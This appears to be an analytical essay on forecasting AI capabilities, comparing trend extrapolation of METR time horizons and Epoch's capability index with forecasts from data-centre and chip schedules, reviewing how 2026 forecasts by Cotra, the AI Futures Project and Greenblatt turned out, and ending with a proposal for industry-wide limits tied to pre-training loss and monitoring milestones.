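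The recent slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons* considers a scenario where the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was temporary and time horizons go back to doubling every seven months. Models would still have time horizons about ten times as long as they would have had without the fast growth, but forecasts that extend the fast line would soon be far too high.

### Forecasting from data centres and chips

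Because companies arrange sites and chips long in advance, outsiders can estimate when a run of a given size becomes possible. Turning that into a forecast of benchmark scores takes four assumptions:

1. The data centre opens on time.
2. The company devotes a predictable share of its chips to one run.
3. Extra compute improves the model by a known amount.
4. The run works, and the company post-trains and releases the result.

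Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes year-by-year estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). He assumes that a run lasts three months and that the chips reach 40% of their maximum speed. For 2027, he expects a leading company to have 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the start of the year and to use about 1 gigawatt for pre-training. That gigawatt would power roughly 800,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, enough for a run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

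The last column of the table shows years above trend, calculated from his figures with the earlier formula. The calculation assumes that compute on trend grows 4.5-fold a year and effective compute 16-fold.

| Model year | Power for pre-training | Compute (FLOP) | Growth in a year | Effect on position against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.2× | −3 months |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6× | None |
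| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3× | −1 month |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4× | −2 weeks |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.25× | −5.5 months |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× | −3 months |

On these figures, the largest runs of the next few years will keep models close to the trend, but slower growth in compute will put them about ten months behind it by 2031. If a single company released a 2027-sized model only six months after a 2026-sized one, however, the new model would be about three and a half months ahead of the trend.

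The 2026 row is surprising because that was the year of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's new base models. The likely explanation is that companies could finally run models as large as their training compute allowed. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, written before those models appeared, predicted this from the delivery of Nvidia's new racks. It was right that larger models were coming, but knowing this was not enough to predict how they would score.

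Text is another limit. Nesov assumes that companies have about 200 trillion distinct tokens to train on, while his 2028 model would ideally use 900 trillion. He expects companies to make up for the shortage partly by repeating text and partly by making the network bigger. After allowing for this and for more efficient network designs, he estimates that the 2028 model would have perhaps 20 times the effective pre-training compute of the 2026 one. At the 9 ECI points per tenfold increase that Ho and colleagues found in Llama models, that would add about 12 points. Epoch AI's trend line rises 28 points in two years, so more than half of the expected progress would have to come from elsewhere, mostly post-training and better methods. Those don't have a construction schedule, so even a forecast from inputs usually extends a trend line for them.

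### Is a bigger model a one-time gain?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, LessWrong users argued about whether the jump could happen again. One called it a one-time gain from adding parameters, whereas a company can keep improving its practice tasks. Another replied that models can keep growing until ASML's machines for printing advanced chips run short. This user thought pre-training with 500 times GPT-4's compute was probably possible by 2028, and expected 5,000 times by about 2031. Nesov's estimates pass those levels at about the same time or slightly earlier.

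Both sides have a point. Each increase in size raises scores once, and a regular series of increases becomes part of the trend. Models will rise further above the line only if the increases come faster than before, but Nesov's figures show compute growing at its old rate or more slowly.

### Why input forecasts miss

GPT-4.5 is the usual counterexample. Someone who knew its compute in advance and expected the biggest run to produce the best model would have been wrong, because smaller reasoning models were already ahead. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt mentions rumours of other disappointing large runs. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, blames bugs that are hard to track down. Greenblatt says companies respond by doing more of their work on smaller models, accepting a weaker result from each run in return for more attempts. A company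 with enough chips for a giant run may therefore choose not to attempt one.

The return on compute is also uncertain. In May 2025, Greenblatt thought reinforcement learning offered better returns than more pre-training. By April 2026, he expected large returns from scaling up pre-training.

Mythos is a useful test of the formula. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 probably used at most four times the pre-training compute of Claude Opus 4. If Mythos Preview had the same base model as Mythos 5, the formula puts it only about a week above trend, because it came more than ten months after Opus 4. On Anthropic's index, it was five months above trend. Either Nesov's estimate of the increase in compute is too low, or most of the jump came from better methods and post-training, which a forecast based on chip counts would not have included.

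Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, went wrong in the same way. It used spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to predict when advanced AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she came close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Algorithmic progress is harder for outsiders to track because most research ideas, unlike data centres, are hidden from them.

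### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains Cotra's mistake. She extended a trend line, relying mostly on the oldest and slowest of three trends. Starting from a horizon of five hours, the trend since 2019 gave about 16 hours at the end of 2026, the trend since 2024 gave 43, and the trend for 2025 alone gave 54. She now thinks the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. Her mistake came before Mythos Preview, so a surprise training run did not cause it.

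Her January forecast may turn out better than she feared. METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, well inside her original range. The figure isn't conclusive, because METR had switched to harder tasks, but it doesn't support the revised guess of more than 100 hours. She also predicted an ECI of 169 for the end of December, and Epoch AI's line had reached 168.8 by December 3.

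Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also revised their forecasts before they had data on Mythos Preview. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). They also forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that both forecasters had moved towards later dates during 2025. They reversed direction as new data points changed the apparent slope.

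By August the group was correcting explicitly for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the speed-up from using AI for coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain above 1 had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats that rate as misleading because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend. The group recalculated as if Mythos Preview had come out when the old trend would have reached its score, and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. This sensibly keeps one jump from steepening the whole forecast. One of the forecasters still warned that the forecasting model didn't fully account for a rumoured backlog of gains from pre-training, which might push progress in 2026 above trend.

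Greenblatt, who had argued that trends already include such advances, also changed his forecast. He had expected progress in 2026 to be somewhat slower than in 2025. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he expected it to be a good deal faster. He cited a large increase in training compute (probably mostly for pre-training), several recent models that had beaten his expectations, and some very large programming projects that AI had completed.

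He was right that a pre-training step was coming, although by then he knew that Mythos existed. Public scores don't show the faster progress he forecast for the year. The leading models of 2026 stayed close to the same ECI line as those of 2025, and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is almost the same as the 3.5 months it measured for 2025. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic, where progress nearly doubled in speed, fits his forecast better.

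These forecasts are too few to show which method is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names the shortage of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field and recommends monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends.

### A combined forecast

A forecaster can use both methods as long as large runs aren't counted twice. Epoch AI's line stood at 168.8 on 3 December 2026 and rises 14 points a year, so it will reach 182.8 a year later. Suppose that a large run adds 6 points, about the gap between Mythos Preview and the line through earlier Claude models, and that the trend includes one such run every two years. Large runs then account for an average of 3 of the 14 points each year, so the forecast is a rise of 11 points in a year without a large run and 17 in a year with one.

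The hardware schedule helps to set the odds for the coming year. For example, there might be a 90% chance that a company has the chips and attempts such a run, and an 80% chance that it works and the model reaches the public in time. Together that is about 70%. The forecast is then

expected score = line + (p − p₀) × J

Here p is the chance of a large run this year, p₀ is the yearly frequency of large runs already built into the line, and J is the number of points a large run adds. The forecast is 182.8 + (0.7 − 0.5) × 6 = 184.0, which is only 1.2 points above the line, or one month of progress.

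| Chance of a large run | Expected score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 181.0 | 171 to 191 |
| 50% | 182.8 | 173 to 193 |
| 70% | 184.0 | 174 to 194 |
| 100% | 185.8 | 177 to 195 |

The ranges assume that, apart from the large run, the forecast has a 90% chance of being within 9 points. The 9-point figure is a rough guess based on how Epoch AI's published interval widens over time. Even being certain of a large run would change the forecast by much less than its ordinary error.

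Much of the disagreement between the two methods depends on p₀. If the line already includes a large run every two years, Greenblatt's argument mostly holds and the correction is small. If the line comes from a period with no large runs, p₀ is zero and the forecast rises to 187.0, almost four months ahead of the line. The correction also depends on J. Mythos Preview was only one or two points above the industry line, and if a run adds only 2 points, the correction at 70% shrinks to ten days.

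### Internal models and OpenAI's proposed limits

Public scores lag behind what companies already have. In early April 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the 80% time horizon at a little over one hour for the best public models and a little under two hours for the best internal ones. This gap is slightly less than one doubling, or about three months at the recent pace. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Claude Fable 5, and the industry line rises 4 points in that time. If companies hold back more of their strongest models, public scores could fall below the line even while training runs keep growing.

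Companies can get an earlier warning from pre-training loss, because they can measure it before post-training begins. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity on the company's test code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He is extrapolating from a small number of cases, the abilities that appeared as the loss fell below 0.8. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

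He gives no date, and the two methods give very different ones. OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.1 in the seven months before GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months. A calculation from compute depends on the minimum loss, which is unknown. With the Chinchilla exponent, the same fall needs about 8 times the compute if the minimum is 0.5, but about 700 times if it is 0.65. On Nesov's schedule, an eightfold increase takes between one and two years, but a 700-fold increase would come after 2031, because that year's run is only 170 times the size of the 2026 one. Better algorithms would bring both dates forward.

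Pachocki thinks AI itself might supply those algorithms. He writes that as soon as 2027 it could produce a flood of advances in pre-training, like the recent one in mathematics, and that research on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. Forecasts based on an old trend line or a construction schedule would miss these advances.

He therefore proposes that AI developers agree on a series of common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

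Companies would first need a measure that works across their different test sets and training data. A limit on loss alone would also allow post-training to continue. GPT-5.5 is far ahead of GPT-4.5 at a similar loss, which suggests that the limit would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.
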